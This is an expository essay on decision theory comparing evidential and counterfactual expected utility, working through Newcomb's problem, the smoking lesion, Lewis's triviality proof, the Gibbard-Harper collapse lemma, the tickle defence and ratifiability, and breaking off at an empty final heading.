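# Counterfactual and evidential expectations of an action, and whether they must converge

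## What are the two expectations of an action, and when do they differ?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. In most versions, each possible outcome has a utility, a number for how much the agent wants it. An action's expected utility is the sum of these utilities, each weighted by the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action. The agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility. But the phrase "if the agent takes the action" is ambiguous. It can refer to what one should expect on learning that the agent takes the action, or to what would happen if the agent took it.

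For most actions the two questions have the same answer. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* gives an example in which the answers differ. If someone learns that their watch is a Rolex and not a Timex, they have good evidence that they are rich, because most people who buy Rolexes are rich. But buying a Rolex would make them poorer, because it costs far more than a Timex.

Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years over which question should guide a choice, and Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, sees no consensus coming. A second, underlying issue is whether a rational agent could keep getting different answers to the two questions, or whether reflection and experience would bring the answers together. Addressing this issue requires exact definitions of both quantities and an account of what makes them differ.

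### The two definitions

U is the utility that the agent ends up with, and Act is the action it performs. The agent is uncertain about both beforehand, so it assigns probabilities to its own actions as well as to its utility. These probabilities are degrees of belief and may not fit the facts. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists rarely distinguish the average payoff an agent believes it will get from the real average, which makes it hard to judge how well a theory performs.

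The conditional probability of B given A is the fraction of A's probability in which B is also true:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Philosophers call this the ratio formula. It has no value when P(A) is zero.

The evidential expectation of an action a, or edt(a) for short, is the expected utility conditional on the agent's taking a:

edt(a) = E(U | Act = a)

The evidential expectation of an action a, written edt(a), is the average utility over the possibilities in which the agent does a, weighted by their probabilities after rescaling them to add up to 1. Under the ratio formula, an action has no evidential expectation if the agent gives it probability zero. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the action with the highest edt(a).

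The counterfactual expectation, cdt(a), is the expected utility if the agent were to take a. To pin that down one needs an account of "what would happen if", and philosophers have proposed several. Informally, as Schwarz describes it, one pictures a world that resembles the actual one up to the moment of choice, lets it depart just far enough for the agent to do a, and runs it forward by the usual laws. The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned this into a procedure. Draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and attach to each variable an equation that fixes its value from its causes. To find out what would happen under a, delete the equation that normally determines the action, which cuts every arrow leading into it, and put a in its place. Then recompute everything downstream of the action and leave the rest alone. Pearl writes this operation as do(Act = a), so on the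 causal account

cdt(a) = E(U | do(Act = a))

The do-operator and ordinary conditioning treat the causes of an action differently. Someone who conditions on a Rolex purchase revises their opinion of what sort of person makes such purchases, while someone who applies the do-operator keeps that opinion fixed and updates only their expectations about what the purchase causes. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the action with the highest cdt(a). The gap for an action is cdt(a) minus edt(a).

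### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard example in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The version here, with small numbers, comes from *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021). An agent faces two boxes, a small one that holds $1 and a large one that holds either $10 or nothing. The agent can take only the large box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A perfect predictor has already predicted the choice and put $10 in the large box only if it predicted one-boxing. Nothing the agent does now will change what the boxes contain. Suppose that utility equals dollars and that the agent, still undecided, gives one-boxing a probability of 0.5.

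Given that the agent one-boxes, the predictor must have foreseen it, so the large box is full and edt(one-box) = 10. Given that the agent two-boxes, the large box is empty and edt(two-box) = 1.

The choice does not causally affect the contents of the large box, so the do-operator leaves the probability that it is full at 0.5 for either action. The causal expectations are therefore cdt(one-box) = 0.5 × 10 = 5 and cdt(two-box) = 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. The agent should take one box under the evidential rule and both boxes under the causal rule.

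The four numbers form a table with a column for each of the two possible states of the world and a row for each action. Each entry is what the action would yield in that state if only physical causes count.

| | The agent in fact one-boxes (large box full) | The agent in fact two-boxes (large box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing would pay | $10 | $0 |
| Two-boxing would pay | $11 | $1 |

The edt values are in the cells where row and column match, 10 at the top left and 1 at the bottom right. The cdt values are the row averages, 5 and 6.

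Supporters of each rule have an argument they regard as decisive. One-boxers point to the results: everybody who takes one box gets $10, and everybody who takes two gets $1. Two-boxers, as Schwarz explains, imagine a friend who can see into the large box and wishes the agent well. She would advise taking both boxes whether the large one is empty or full, because the other box adds a dollar either way. Since the agent already knows what she would advise, two-boxers conclude that the agent should take both. Schwarz compares the richer one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than economy passengers but not because of where they sit.

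Nobody ever observes the other two cells, $0 and $11, and their values depend on which account of counterfactuals one adopts. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) reject the physical account. Their example is two distant calculators, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, yet anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure of the other, because both depend on the same arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence, and they think it also holds between a good predictor and the agent, because the predictor's model of the agent runs the agent's own decision procedure. On their view, the agent should therefore ask what would happen if this procedure had a different output, and under that supposition the prediction changes along with the act. One-boxing would then pay $10 in both columns and two-boxing $1 in both, so the counterfactual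 expectations become 10 and 1, the same as the evidential ones.

"Counterfactual expectation" covers this kind of theory as well as Pearl's, and "physical CDT" refers to the version that counts only physical causation. The broader version requires supposing that a computation had a different output. Logic fixes the output of a given computation, so this supposition is impossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfying account of how to reason from it.

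### A hidden common cause, and cases with no gap

The two expectations can also differ in more ordinary cases, without a predictor. In the 1950s, as Schwarz recounts, tobacco companies promoted the idea that smoking does not cause cancer and that a genetic disposition causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke. Philosophers turned this story into the smoking lesion problem, which is whether an agent who believes the story should smoke.

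Schwarz gives smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10. Smoking without cancer is then worth 1, smoking with cancer −9, abstaining without cancer 0, and abstaining with cancer −10. Let the probability of cancer be 0.8 given that the agent smokes and 0.2 given that it abstains. Then edt(smoke) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and edt(abstain) = 0.2 × (−10) = −2.

For the counterfactual expectations one also needs the probability that the agent smokes. Let it be 0.5, which makes the overall probability of cancer 0.5 too. Smoking does nothing to cause cancer in this story, so that figure stays put whichever action one sets by hand. Hence cdt(smoke) = 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 and cdt(abstain) = 0.5 × (−10) = −5. The causal rule favours smoking and the evidential rule favours abstaining. Statisticians know the pattern as confounding, and Sjölander thinks the problem fairly uncontroversial next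 to Newcomb's: the abstainer gives up a pleasure in order to avoid a piece of bad evidence, and runs exactly the same risk of cancer. (Defenders of EDT reply that an agent who notices its own craving has the bad evidence already, a reply that turns on self-knowledge and needs separate treatment.)

Suppose instead that there is no hidden cause, and a coin toss settled whether a box holds £1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the box or leave it. Taking it neither affects how the coin landed nor gives any evidence about it, so both expectations of taking the box are £500,000.

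The action may also matter a great deal to the outcome without any gap. Schwarz has a student who is 90% confident of passing an exam if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. She values passing without any fun beforehand at 1, failing without fun at −8, passing with fun at 5 and failing with fun at −2. The evidential expectation is 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying. If studying itself accounts for the whole difference in her chances, these are the counterfactual expectations as well. But suppose part of the difference exists because conscientious people both study and pass. Then her studying is partly a sign of a trait she has anyway, and a gap opens. Yudkowsky and Soares state the general condition: the expectations coincide when the action is the cause of every correlation between itself and other things. (For their own theory they allow one exception, the output of the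 decision procedure.)

### Where the gap comes from

One modest assumption, the consistency condition, is enough for an exact formula. It states that if the agent does a, then what would happen if it did a is what does happen. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) credits the condition to James Robins, writing in 1987, and explains it as the requirement that an intervention should change nothing if it sets a variable to the value it already had. Sjölander finds the same idea, stated in terms of possible worlds, in Allan Gibbard and William Harper's 1978 paper, a classic statement of causal decision theory. In that version, if the agent does a, then the world most like the actual one in which it does a is the actual one. Demski treats the condition as an axiom and points out that it makes some counterfactual beliefs refutable, since anyone with a belief about what would happen under a can test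 it by doing a.

The consistency condition can fail. If forcing a patient to swallow a pill causes distress that swallowing it willingly would not, then "what would happen under the pill" is ambiguous, and forced and willing swallowing must be treated as different actions for consistency to hold for each.

Fix an action a, and let C be the utility that would result from a. C has a value in every possibility, including those in which the agent does something else. In the Newcomb table, C for one-boxing is the whole of the first row. By consistency, C equals U wherever the agent does a, so

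edt(a) = E(U | a) = E(C | a)

The counterfactual expectation is the average of C over all the possibilities. Split them according to whether the agent in fact does a, the same step by which *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (2022) breaks up the probability of a counterfactual outcome:

cdt(a) = E(C) = P(a) × E(C | a) + P(not a) × E(C | not a)

Subtract the first line from the second, remembering that P(a) = 1 − P(not a):

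cdt(a) − edt(a) = P(not a) × [E(C | not a) − E(C | a)]

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing would pay $0 in the case where the agent two-boxes and $10 in the case where it one-boxes, so the gap is 0.5 × (0 − 10) = −5. This matches the counterfactual expectation of 5 minus the evidential expectation of 10. For two-boxing, the gap is 0.5 × (11 − 1) = 5, which matches 6 − 1. In the smoking problem, smoking would be worth an average of 0.2 × (−9) + 0.8 × 1 = −1 in the cases where the agent abstains and −7 in the cases where it smokes. The gap is therefore 0.5 × (−1 + 7) = 3, which matches −4 − (−7).

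The gap is the probability that the agent does otherwise, times the difference between how well a would go in those cases and how well it goes in the cases where the agent does a. The formula has no term for predictors or lesions. The difference is zero whenever the agent's doing a carries no information about how well a would go. So there is no gap for the coin-toss box, or for the student as long as her studying is not also a sign of something else.

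People outside philosophy also use E(C | not a). It is the effect a treatment would have had on those who did not take it, and medical statisticians ask the corresponding question about patients who did. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses quantities of this kind to build a decision criterion for machines that learn by trial and error. The learner registers which action it was about to take, then values each option given that inclination, which may carry information about hidden influences on the payoff.

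### Agreeing on values and agreeing on the choice

Two rules can assign different expectations to every action and still choose the same action. Suppose Newcomb's predictor is right 54% of the time, whichever action the agent takes. Then edt(one-box) = 0.54 × 10 = 5.4, and edt(two-box) = 1 + 0.46 × 10 = 5.6. The physical counterfactual expectations are 5 and 6 for an agent who considers the two predictions equally likely. The evidential expectation is therefore 0.4 higher for one-boxing and 0.4 lower for two-boxing, but both rules favour two-boxing. With these prizes, the evidential rule favours one-boxing only if the predictor's accuracy exceeds 55%.

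If the expectations match for every available action, the two rules must choose alike. Equality of expectations is therefore a stronger condition than agreement in choice, and the question of convergence is about equality. Proving that the expectations must be equal would not show which choice is right, because either one can change to match the other. In Newcomb's problem, switching from physical to subjunctive dependence raises cdt to 10 for one-boxing and lowers it to 1 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes. In the smoking problem, if the agent is told whether it has the lesion and smoking is then no further evidence of cancer, edt changes instead, and smoking comes out ahead by 1 on both expectations.

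### Certainty, rarity and what an action can teach

When the agent is certain to do a, the factor P(not a) is zero, so the gap is also zero, whatever the agent believes would have happened otherwise. In the perfect predictor example, if the probability of one-boxing drops from 0.5 to 0.1, cdt(two-box) falls to 2 while edt(two-box) stays at 1, so the gap shrinks from 5 to 1. For one-boxing, cdt is then 1 and edt is 10, a gap of −9. If the probability of one-boxing falls to zero, both expectations of two-boxing are 1, while one-boxing has a counterfactual expectation of 0 and no evidential expectation. An agent certain to two-box therefore has no action for which the two expectations are both defined and different.

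An agent who follows the evidential rule can also end up taking an action just because she was certain she would. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who starts out sure that she will one-box. Because she gives two-boxing zero probability, she cannot condition on it, so she excludes it as an option and one-boxes. If she had started out sure that she would two-box, she would have two-boxed. They object to EDT because an extreme prior belief can make the agent do anything.

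When an agent almost never takes an action, the factor P(not a) is close to 1 and the gap between the two expectations can be very large. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. A sensible agent takes the $100, so if she does take the $1, she probably has a reason, such as a strange man nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. If taking the $1 would make her sure there is such a buyer, the evidential expectation of taking it is $1,000, while the counterfactual expectation on an ordinary day is about $1.

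The formula also limits what the agent can learn. When the agent does a, it observes the resulting payoff, which by consistency is the value of C in a case where it does a. If it faces the same problem many times and keeps records, the average for a will approach E(C | a), which is edt(a). The records give no information about E(C | not a), which cdt(a) also depends on. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may receive the $10 and $1 payoffs any number of times without ever seeing the $11 or the $0. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, starts from the premise that counterfactuals are untestable and shows that an agent who repeats what has worked well in similar problems will follow EDT.

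An exception arises when something unconnected with C picks the action, as a coin does in a randomised medical trial. E(C | a) and E(C | not a) are then equal, and a single set of records is enough to measure both expectations. The exception no longer holds if a predictor can foresee how the coin will land.

An agent that takes only the actions it already rates highly gathers no records about the others. One remedy is forced exploration, where the agent takes each action with some small fixed probability, whatever its expected value. The other is to count the value of information, which is the expected gain in later decisions from what the agent would learn by taking an action. An experiment can then be worth making even when it looks like a loss today. Demski prefers the second remedy, because an agent under forced exploration that had a button for destroying the world would eventually press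 it.

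## Could the two be equal by definition?

English has two kinds of conditional sentence, and they seem to match the two expectations. Suppose a woman plays Newcomb's problem against the perfect predictor and takes only the large box. A friend who has not heard what she chose can be sure that "If she took both boxes, the large box was empty." Once he knows that she took one box and came home with $10, he may consider a different sentence, "If she had taken both boxes, the large box would have been empty." Two-boxers think this second sentence is false, because the money was already there and she would have come home with $11.

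The first sentence is an indicative conditional, and the second is a subjunctive, or counterfactual, one. *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price, 2011) quotes a passage in which the philosopher David Lewis traces the whole dispute to this difference, saying that one-boxers are convinced by indicatives and two-boxers by counterfactuals.

If the meaning of "if" tied both kinds of sentence to the same conditional probabilities, the two expectations could not differ, and anyone who reported a difference would have misunderstood their own words.

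### Stalnaker's thesis and Lewis's proof

Someone rolls a fair die and hides the result. How probable is it that if the die landed even, it landed on six? The natural answer is one third, which is the probability of a six given an even number. Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, connected the meaning of conditionals with conditional probability, and the general claim now bears his name. Writing A → C for "if A, then C", Stalnaker's thesis is that

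P(A → C) = P(C | A), whenever P(A) is above zero.

Lewis argued against the thesis in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities* (1976). His proof assumes that the thesis holds for every rational agent, and that agents who learn something stay rational by conditionalising, which means replacing each old probability with the old probability given what they have learned. It also assumes that A → C expresses the same proposition before and after the agent learns something. He then considers any A and C such that A could be true with or without C.

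1. By the ordinary rules of probability, P(A → C) = P(A → C | C) × P(C) + P(A → C | not C) × P(not C).
2. Suppose the agent learns C. The thesis applies to its new probabilities, so P(A → C | C) = P(C | A and C) = 1.
3. Suppose it learns that C is false. By the same reasoning, P(A → C | not C) = P(C | A and not C) = 0.
4. Putting these values into the first line gives P(A → C) = P(C).
5. But the thesis also applies to the agent's original probabilities, so P(A → C) = P(C | A). Therefore P(C | A) = P(C).

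Then no fact could be evidence for any other. In the die example, 1/3 would have to equal 1/6. Philosophers call this a triviality result, because the thesis can hold only for agents who consider too few possibilities for the proof to apply.

Lewis later answered two objections in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II* (1986). The first is that evidence is usually specific, so nobody learns only "not C". Lewis showed that a contradiction still follows if the agent can learn only the members of some finite set of mutually exclusive evidence propositions. The second is that sensible people never become completely certain of their evidence. Lewis replaced conditionalising with Richard Jeffrey's rule, under which evidence raises the probability of C only part of the way to 1, and again derived a contradiction.

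Lewis's proof rules out a fixed proposition, the same for everyone, whose probability always equals the conditional probability. As Lewis acknowledged, it does not rule out a conditional whose meaning shifts with the speaker's evidence, and Bacon (2014), in *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context*, showed that a version of this kind is consistent. The proof also does not refute Ernest Adams's older claim that the conditional probability measures how assertable an indicative conditional is, whether or not it measures the probability that the sentence is true. Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, thinks Lewis's argument demands too much of a rational requirement.

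Even if the thesis were fully rescued, the two expectations would not have to be equal. The evidential expectation needs only the ratio P(A and C) / P(A), not a conditional sentence. Causalists already accept that the probability of an indicative conditional equals this ratio, but they need a reason to accept the same for counterfactuals.

### Expected utility from counterfactuals

Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper gave causal decision theory a formula with counterfactuals in it. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, sets it beside the evidential one. Write a □→ s for "if the agent were to do a, state s would obtain", and V(s and a) for the value of doing a in that state. Then, summing over the states,

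cdt(a) = Σ P(a □→ s) × V(s and a)

edt(a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(s and a)

Her example has the same structure as the smoking problem. Anxious people are more likely to see therapists, but the visits do not cause the anxiety. P(anxious | therapist) is therefore higher than P(anxious), while the probability that a person would be anxious if they went equals P(anxious).

The formulas agree if P(a □→ s) = P(s | a) for every state s. Gibbard and Harper show that this holds if the counterfactual is probabilistically independent of the act, so that P(a □→ s | a) = P(a □→ s). This is the condition for a zero gap, applied to one state at a time. It fails in Newcomb's problem, where the undecided agent assigns probability 0.5 to "if I were to take one box, it would be full", but probability 1 to the same sentence given that it takes one box.

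The causal formula has no term for causation, and some philosophers doubt that it captures what an action causes. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), Hedden points to overdetermination, where an action causes a good outcome that would have happened anyway. He prefers the counterfactual rule, but denies that it is a version of causal decision theory.

### Imaging

On Stalnaker's account, a conditional is true in a world if its consequent is true in the most similar world where its antecedent is true. Lewis also showed in his 1976 paper that the probability of such a conditional is the probability its consequent has after imaging on its antecedent. Imaging on A moves all of each world's probability to the most similar world where A is true. Conditioning on A instead discards the worlds where A is false and scales up the others in proportion.

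Three possible worlds from Newcomb's problem are enough to show that the two operations differ. The middle world has an initial probability of zero because the predictor is perfect.

| World | Before | Conditioning on one-boxing | Imaging on one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box taken, large box full ($10) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One box taken, large box empty ($0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes taken, large box empty ($1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

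Conditioning on one-boxing discards the third world, so the evidential expectation is $10. Imaging on one-boxing moves the third world's probability to the world with the same empty box but a different choice, so the physical counterfactual expectation is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = $5. Imaging also gives positive probability to a world that had zero, which conditioning can never do.

The result depends on what "most similar" means. The table treats worlds as similar if the boxes have the same contents. If keeping the predictor accurate matters more, the one-boxing world most similar to the third is the first, so imaging moves all the probability there and the expected payoff is $10 again. Dorst argues in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that Gibbard and Harper's own theory agrees with evidential decision theory on a plausible interpretation, because counterfactuals don't always track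 causal relations. The general theory of counterfactuals therefore allows the two expectations to differ but doesn't require it. Whether they differ depends on the similarity relation, and one-boxers and two-boxers would choose different relations.

### The collapse lemma

Agreement is possible without taking a side on similarity. In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan argued that an agent should use the causal beliefs it will have once it has acted, because these will be better informed than its present ones. In his example, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator, and she wants to shoot only if she will hit him. A brain lesion causes both murderous impulses and bad aim. Mary thinks she probably will not shoot and probably does not have the lesion, so at present she is confident that she would hit him if she shot. But given that she does shoot, she probably has the lesion and would miss.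 Egan concluded that she should not shoot, although he accepted two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

His proposal replaces P(a □→ s) in the causal formula with P(a □→ s | a), the agent's credence in the counterfactual given that it acts. (A credence is a degree of belief.) According to the collapse lemma, which Fusco traces to Gibbard and Harper's paper, this new quantity is just P(s | a):

P(a □→ s | a) = P((a □→ s) and a) / P(a), by the ratio formula

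= P(s and a) / P(a), by the consistency condition

= P(s | a)

Egan's theory therefore becomes evidential decision theory, and he cannot use it to recommend two-boxing. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, Demski (2018) argues that an agent should not hold counterfactual beliefs it could systematically correct, and he cites the lemma as a similar academic argument.

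Causalists could try to reject the consistency condition. Lewis rejected a stronger principle that Gibbard and Harper used, on which either "if I flipped this coin, it would land heads" or "if I flipped it, it would land tails" must be true. Neither seems right for a fair coin that nobody flips. Lewis instead put chances into the consequent, as in "if I flipped it, the chance of heads would be one half." But Fusco proves that the lemma holds for Lewis's version too. Some logicians reject consistency itself as a law of logic, as Leitgeb (2012) does in a probabilistic account of counterfactuals. This blocks the proof, but it also means that an agent could do a, see s follow, and still deny that s would happen if it did a.

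A less drastic reply is to accept the lemma but deny that it concerns the right quantity. The lemma equates P(s | a) with the agent's credence in the counterfactual after acting, whereas causal decision theory uses the agent's credence before acting, which does not appear in the proof. The argument therefore needs Egan's premise that a deliberating agent should adopt its later opinion early. Lewis warned, in another passage that Price quotes, that replacing unconditional credences with credences conditional on the act would turn his theory into the evidential one. On this reply, Egan's argument is a new form of the appeal to evidence that two-boxers had already rejected. Mary's case still needs explaining, because she would shoot on the basis of a belief that her aim is good, which she expects to lose as soon as she pulls the trigger.

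Fusco prefers to deny that agents should update on counterfactuals by conditionalising. She compares counterfactuals with "might" claims. Someone who accepts that it might be raining should give rain some probability, but conditionalising cannot raise a probability from zero. Accepting a counterfactual about chances may also change beliefs in some way other than conditionalising. She suggests that after doing a, the agent should believe in each state to a degree equal to the chance it had thought the state would have if it did a.

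This rule has an odd result in Newcomb's problem if it is applied without restriction. An agent that has just taken both boxes would still think it 50% likely that the large box is full, even though it knows that a perfect predictor foresaw the choice. Causalists want to set that evidence aside while choosing, but they have no reason to ignore it afterwards. Fusco offers the suggestion only as a starting point.

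### Chances in place of propositions

A view associated with the philosopher Brian Skyrms avoids asking whether a counterfactual is true. It takes the agent's credence in a counterfactual to be an expected conditional chance. Let each k be a hypothesis about the objective chances, and let Ch_k(s | a) be the chance of s given a on that hypothesis. The credence in a □→ s should be

Σ P(k) × Ch_k(s | a)

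The weights are the unconditional P(k), so the agent does not revise its opinion of the hypotheses when it supposes that it does a. Schwarz notes that Lewis used the same kind of conditioning within separate compartments to define imaging in his causal decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, the chance that the large box is full is already 1 or 0 when the agent chooses. An undecided agent gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5, and the formula gives the physical counterfactual expectations of $5 and $6.

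J. R. G. Williams, in *Counterfactual Triviality* (2012), adapted Lewis's proof to argue against this view. An agent that knows the chances should adopt them as its credences, so if the view is right, the chance of a □→ s must equal the chance of s given a. Chances also change over time as credences do under conditionalising, with each later chance equal to the earlier chance given the events that have happened since. This replaces the assumption about learning in the 1976 proof, and the same five steps lead to the conclusion that the chance of s given a is just the chance of s.

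One way to resist the proof is to tie the counterfactual only to the chances immediately before the action, since the proof needs the equation to hold for later chances as well. Another is to deny that counterfactuals express ordinary propositions. Hájek (2014) observes that this reverses the usual order. For most sentences, philosophers start with truth conditions and derive probabilities from them, whereas much of the literature on conditionals starts with the probabilities.

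The second option would help a causalist respond to the collapse lemma, whose proof treats a □→ s as a proposition that can be true together with a. The proof needs such a proposition, but the expected chance is well defined without one. The expected chance can also still differ from the evidential expectation, because its weights leave out whatever the act would reveal.

### Defining causation by its role in choice

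Price tries to derive the agreement between the two expectations from the concept of causation. He starts from Lewis's view that nothing deserves to be called chance unless knowing about it could guide a rational person's credences. Price argues that, similarly, nothing deserves to be called causation unless it can guide a rational person's choices.

He defines B as causally dependent on A if and only if an expert agent would take P(B | A) to differ from P(B) when working out the evidential expectation of bringing A about. The probabilities must be those of someone deciding whether to do A, not those of a spectator. Causal beliefs are by definition beliefs about the conditional probabilities that evidential decision theory needs, so the two rules cannot conflict.

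He supports this with a free bet on a fair coin, which pays $100 for a correct bet on heads or $50 for a correct bet on tails. Someone with a reliable crystal ball then reports that the coin lands tails on 99% of the occasions when the agent bets. Betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25 if the agent goes by the chances, but $1 and $49.50 if the agent goes by the evidence. Lewis held that evidence of this kind should override known chances, so by his own view he ought to bet on tails.

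Price next adds the option of not betting, which no sensible person would take. The report is now evidence about the coin only given that the agent bets. Price argues that Lewis's theory, which uses unconditional credences, therefore goes back to 0.5 and favours heads, so the added option reverses the choice between the other two.

The example is less damaging than it looks, at least if the states are heads and tails. An agent that expects to take a free bet also expects tails. If q is its probability of betting, its unconditional probability of heads is 0.5 − 0.49q, and the causal rule favours heads only when q is below about 0.34. Lewis set such cases aside, saying he had no firm views about them. But Price is right that this is an uncomfortable position for someone with firm views about Newcomb's problem.

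On the new definition, the contents of the large box causally depend on the choice, so both rules favour one-boxing. Price also rejects the two-boxer's counterfactual, holding that in the version with small prizes, a one-boxer who had taken both boxes would have come home with $1, not $11.

Price tests for dependence by imagining that a random device assigns the action. In the smoking problem, people assigned not to smoke would have the gene as often as anyone else, so having the gene does not depend on smoking, and the agent should smoke. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor could foresee even the random assignment, one-boxers would still end up richer, so what is in the boxes does depend on the choice. Price grants that a realistic predictor would fail to foresee it, in which case both rules favour taking two boxes. The test works only if a deliberating agent's own conditional probabilities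 match those in the random trial. Price defends this assumption partly with the tickle defence, the reply about noticed cravings in the smoking problem.

Price expects readers to object that this is "a verbal trick" that changes the meaning of "cause", and replies that they may keep the old meaning. Price argues that they must then accept exceptions to causal decision theory, just as Lewis accepted exceptions to the rule that credence follows chance, and that one-boxing is rational either way.

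But two-boxers dispute this, and they can make their argument from the friend who can see into the large box without using the word "cause". One can still use the numbers 5 and 6 to guide a choice, whatever one calls them. Price answers that two-boxers have never explained why such numbers should guide a choice. He also cites Lewis's admission that the debate was deadlocked, but a deadlock doesn't entitle either side to settle the matter by definition.

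Dohrn, in *Egan and Agents*, replies to an earlier, 1991 version of Price's argument. In it, Coco loves chocolate and fears migraine, and a hidden bodily state causes both his craving and the migraine. Price argued that if Coco abstained only to avoid bad news, his motive would set him apart from ordinary abstainers. Coco would have no idea how likely people with that motive are to have the hidden state, so Price concluded that he should ignore the correlation and eat the chocolate.

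Dohrn objects that the same reasoning would lead to a bad choice in another of Egan's cases, where Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths and is confident that only a psychopath would press it. If Paul ignored that correlation too, he would press the button and probably die. Dohrn adds that the argument does not fit Newcomb's original problem, where one-boxers cannot be divided by whether they wanted the good news, because all of them did.

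Dohrn himself thinks the evidential rule misleads Coco whichever state he is in. Eating and abstaining get different values because the rule assigns the hidden state a different probability under each, even though Coco knows the state will be the same whatever he does. Suppose a migraine is worth −100 and chocolate 1, and the probability of migraine is 0.9 if he eats and 0.2 if he abstains. The evidential expectations are then −89 for eating and −20 for abstaining. Dohrn would have Coco use a single made-up probability for both options, such as the average of 0.55. Eating is then worth −54 and abstaining −55, so Coco eats.

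In the small version of Newcomb's problem, averaging the probabilities of 1 and 0 gives the large box a 50% probability of being full under either choice. The revised evidential values are then $5 and $6, the same as the physical counterfactual expectations. Price and Dohrn both remove the disagreement between the rules, but Price redefines causation to fit the evidence, which leads an agent to take one box, while Dohrn adjusts the evidential probabilities to fit causation, which leads an agent to take two.

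## Does an agent that knows its own reasons still see a difference?

In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells took a less drastic approach than Price or Dohrn. He kept both rules unchanged and argued that they agree for an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires.

### The tickle defence

Suppose 200 people face the smoking problem. A hundred have the lesion and will all get cancer, and the other hundred don't have it and won't get cancer. Eighty of those with the lesion smoke, and so do twenty of those without it. So 80 of the 100 smokers and 20 of the 100 abstainers get cancer, matching the original problem's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

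Now suppose the lesion produces a craving in everyone who has it and in nobody else. Everyone can then tell whether they have the lesion, and both expectations are higher by 1 for smoking than for not smoking, as they were earlier for an agent who knew whether they had it.

The craving screens off the act from the disease, meaning that the act gives no further evidence about the disease to someone who already knows about the craving. Philosophers call such a signal a tickle, after an imaginary tickle in the little finger that the agent feels only when the large box is full. People facing Newcomb's problem have no such tickle, but Eells thought that a reflective agent always has what came to be called a metatickle, a full description of its own beliefs and desires. Khan (2023) sets out Eells's argument in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Let T be this description, C the hidden common cause,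 A the act and S the state of the world that the agent cares about.

1. The common cause can influence a rational agent's act only through its beliefs and desires. Given T, it makes no further difference: P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).
2. Independence runs both ways, so given T the act is no evidence about the common cause: P(C | T and A) = P(C | T and not A).
3. The act was evidence about S only because it was evidence about C. Therefore P(S | A and T) = P(S | T).

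An agent that knows T therefore uses the same probabilities for both expectations, and there is no gap.

Step 1 is the weak point. A lesion could make someone's hand reach for the cigarette without giving them any desire for it, or it could change how they weigh their desires. Eells set the second possibility aside by assuming that an agent would expect its training and general make-up to overwhelm any such influence.

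### Ratifiable choices

Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory in the 1960s, came to think that Newcomb's agent should take both boxes. He proposed that agents should make only ratifiable choices, which still look best once the agent takes into account that it is going to make them. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, turned this into a formula. Let cdt(b | a) be the counterfactual expectation of b for an agent that has just learned that it will do a. Then a is ratifiable if

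cdt(a | a) ≥ cdt(b | a) for every alternative b.

The left-hand side is the evidential expectation of a. The following table applies the test to the two standard problems.

| The agent learns that it will | Value of doing so | Value of the alternative | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 11 | No |
| Take both boxes | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Smoke | −7 | −8 | Yes |
| Abstain | −2 | −1 | No |

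An evidential agent that considers only ratifiable acts therefore takes both boxes and smokes. But the ratifiability test compares an act's evidential expectation with the counterfactual expectations of the alternatives, so the agent must already know what its acts cannot influence. Skyrms observes that an agent with this knowledge could get the same answer more simply by maximising counterfactual expectation.

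Ratifiability also doesn't make the two expectations equal. Skyrms shows this with a Nice Demon, who foresees the agent's act perfectly and wants to reward the agent. Act 1 yields 1 if the demon foresaw it, Act 2 yields 2 if the demon foresaw it, and a mismatch yields nothing. Both acts are ratifiable, but if the agent starts out 90% sure that it will choose Act 1, the evidential expectations are 1 and 2, and the counterfactual ones are 0.9 and 0.2.

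As the agent becomes certain of Act 1, cdt(Act 2) falls to zero while edt(Act 2) stays at 2. Further thought cannot close this gap because the agent assigns zero probability to a mismatch, and if it later raised that probability, a bettor could sell it a set of bets that loses whatever happens. Skyrms concludes that no coherent and continuous process of deliberation brings the two expectations together from every starting point. He leaves open the reply that an ideal agent should never have started with such beliefs.

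### Four assumptions and a proof

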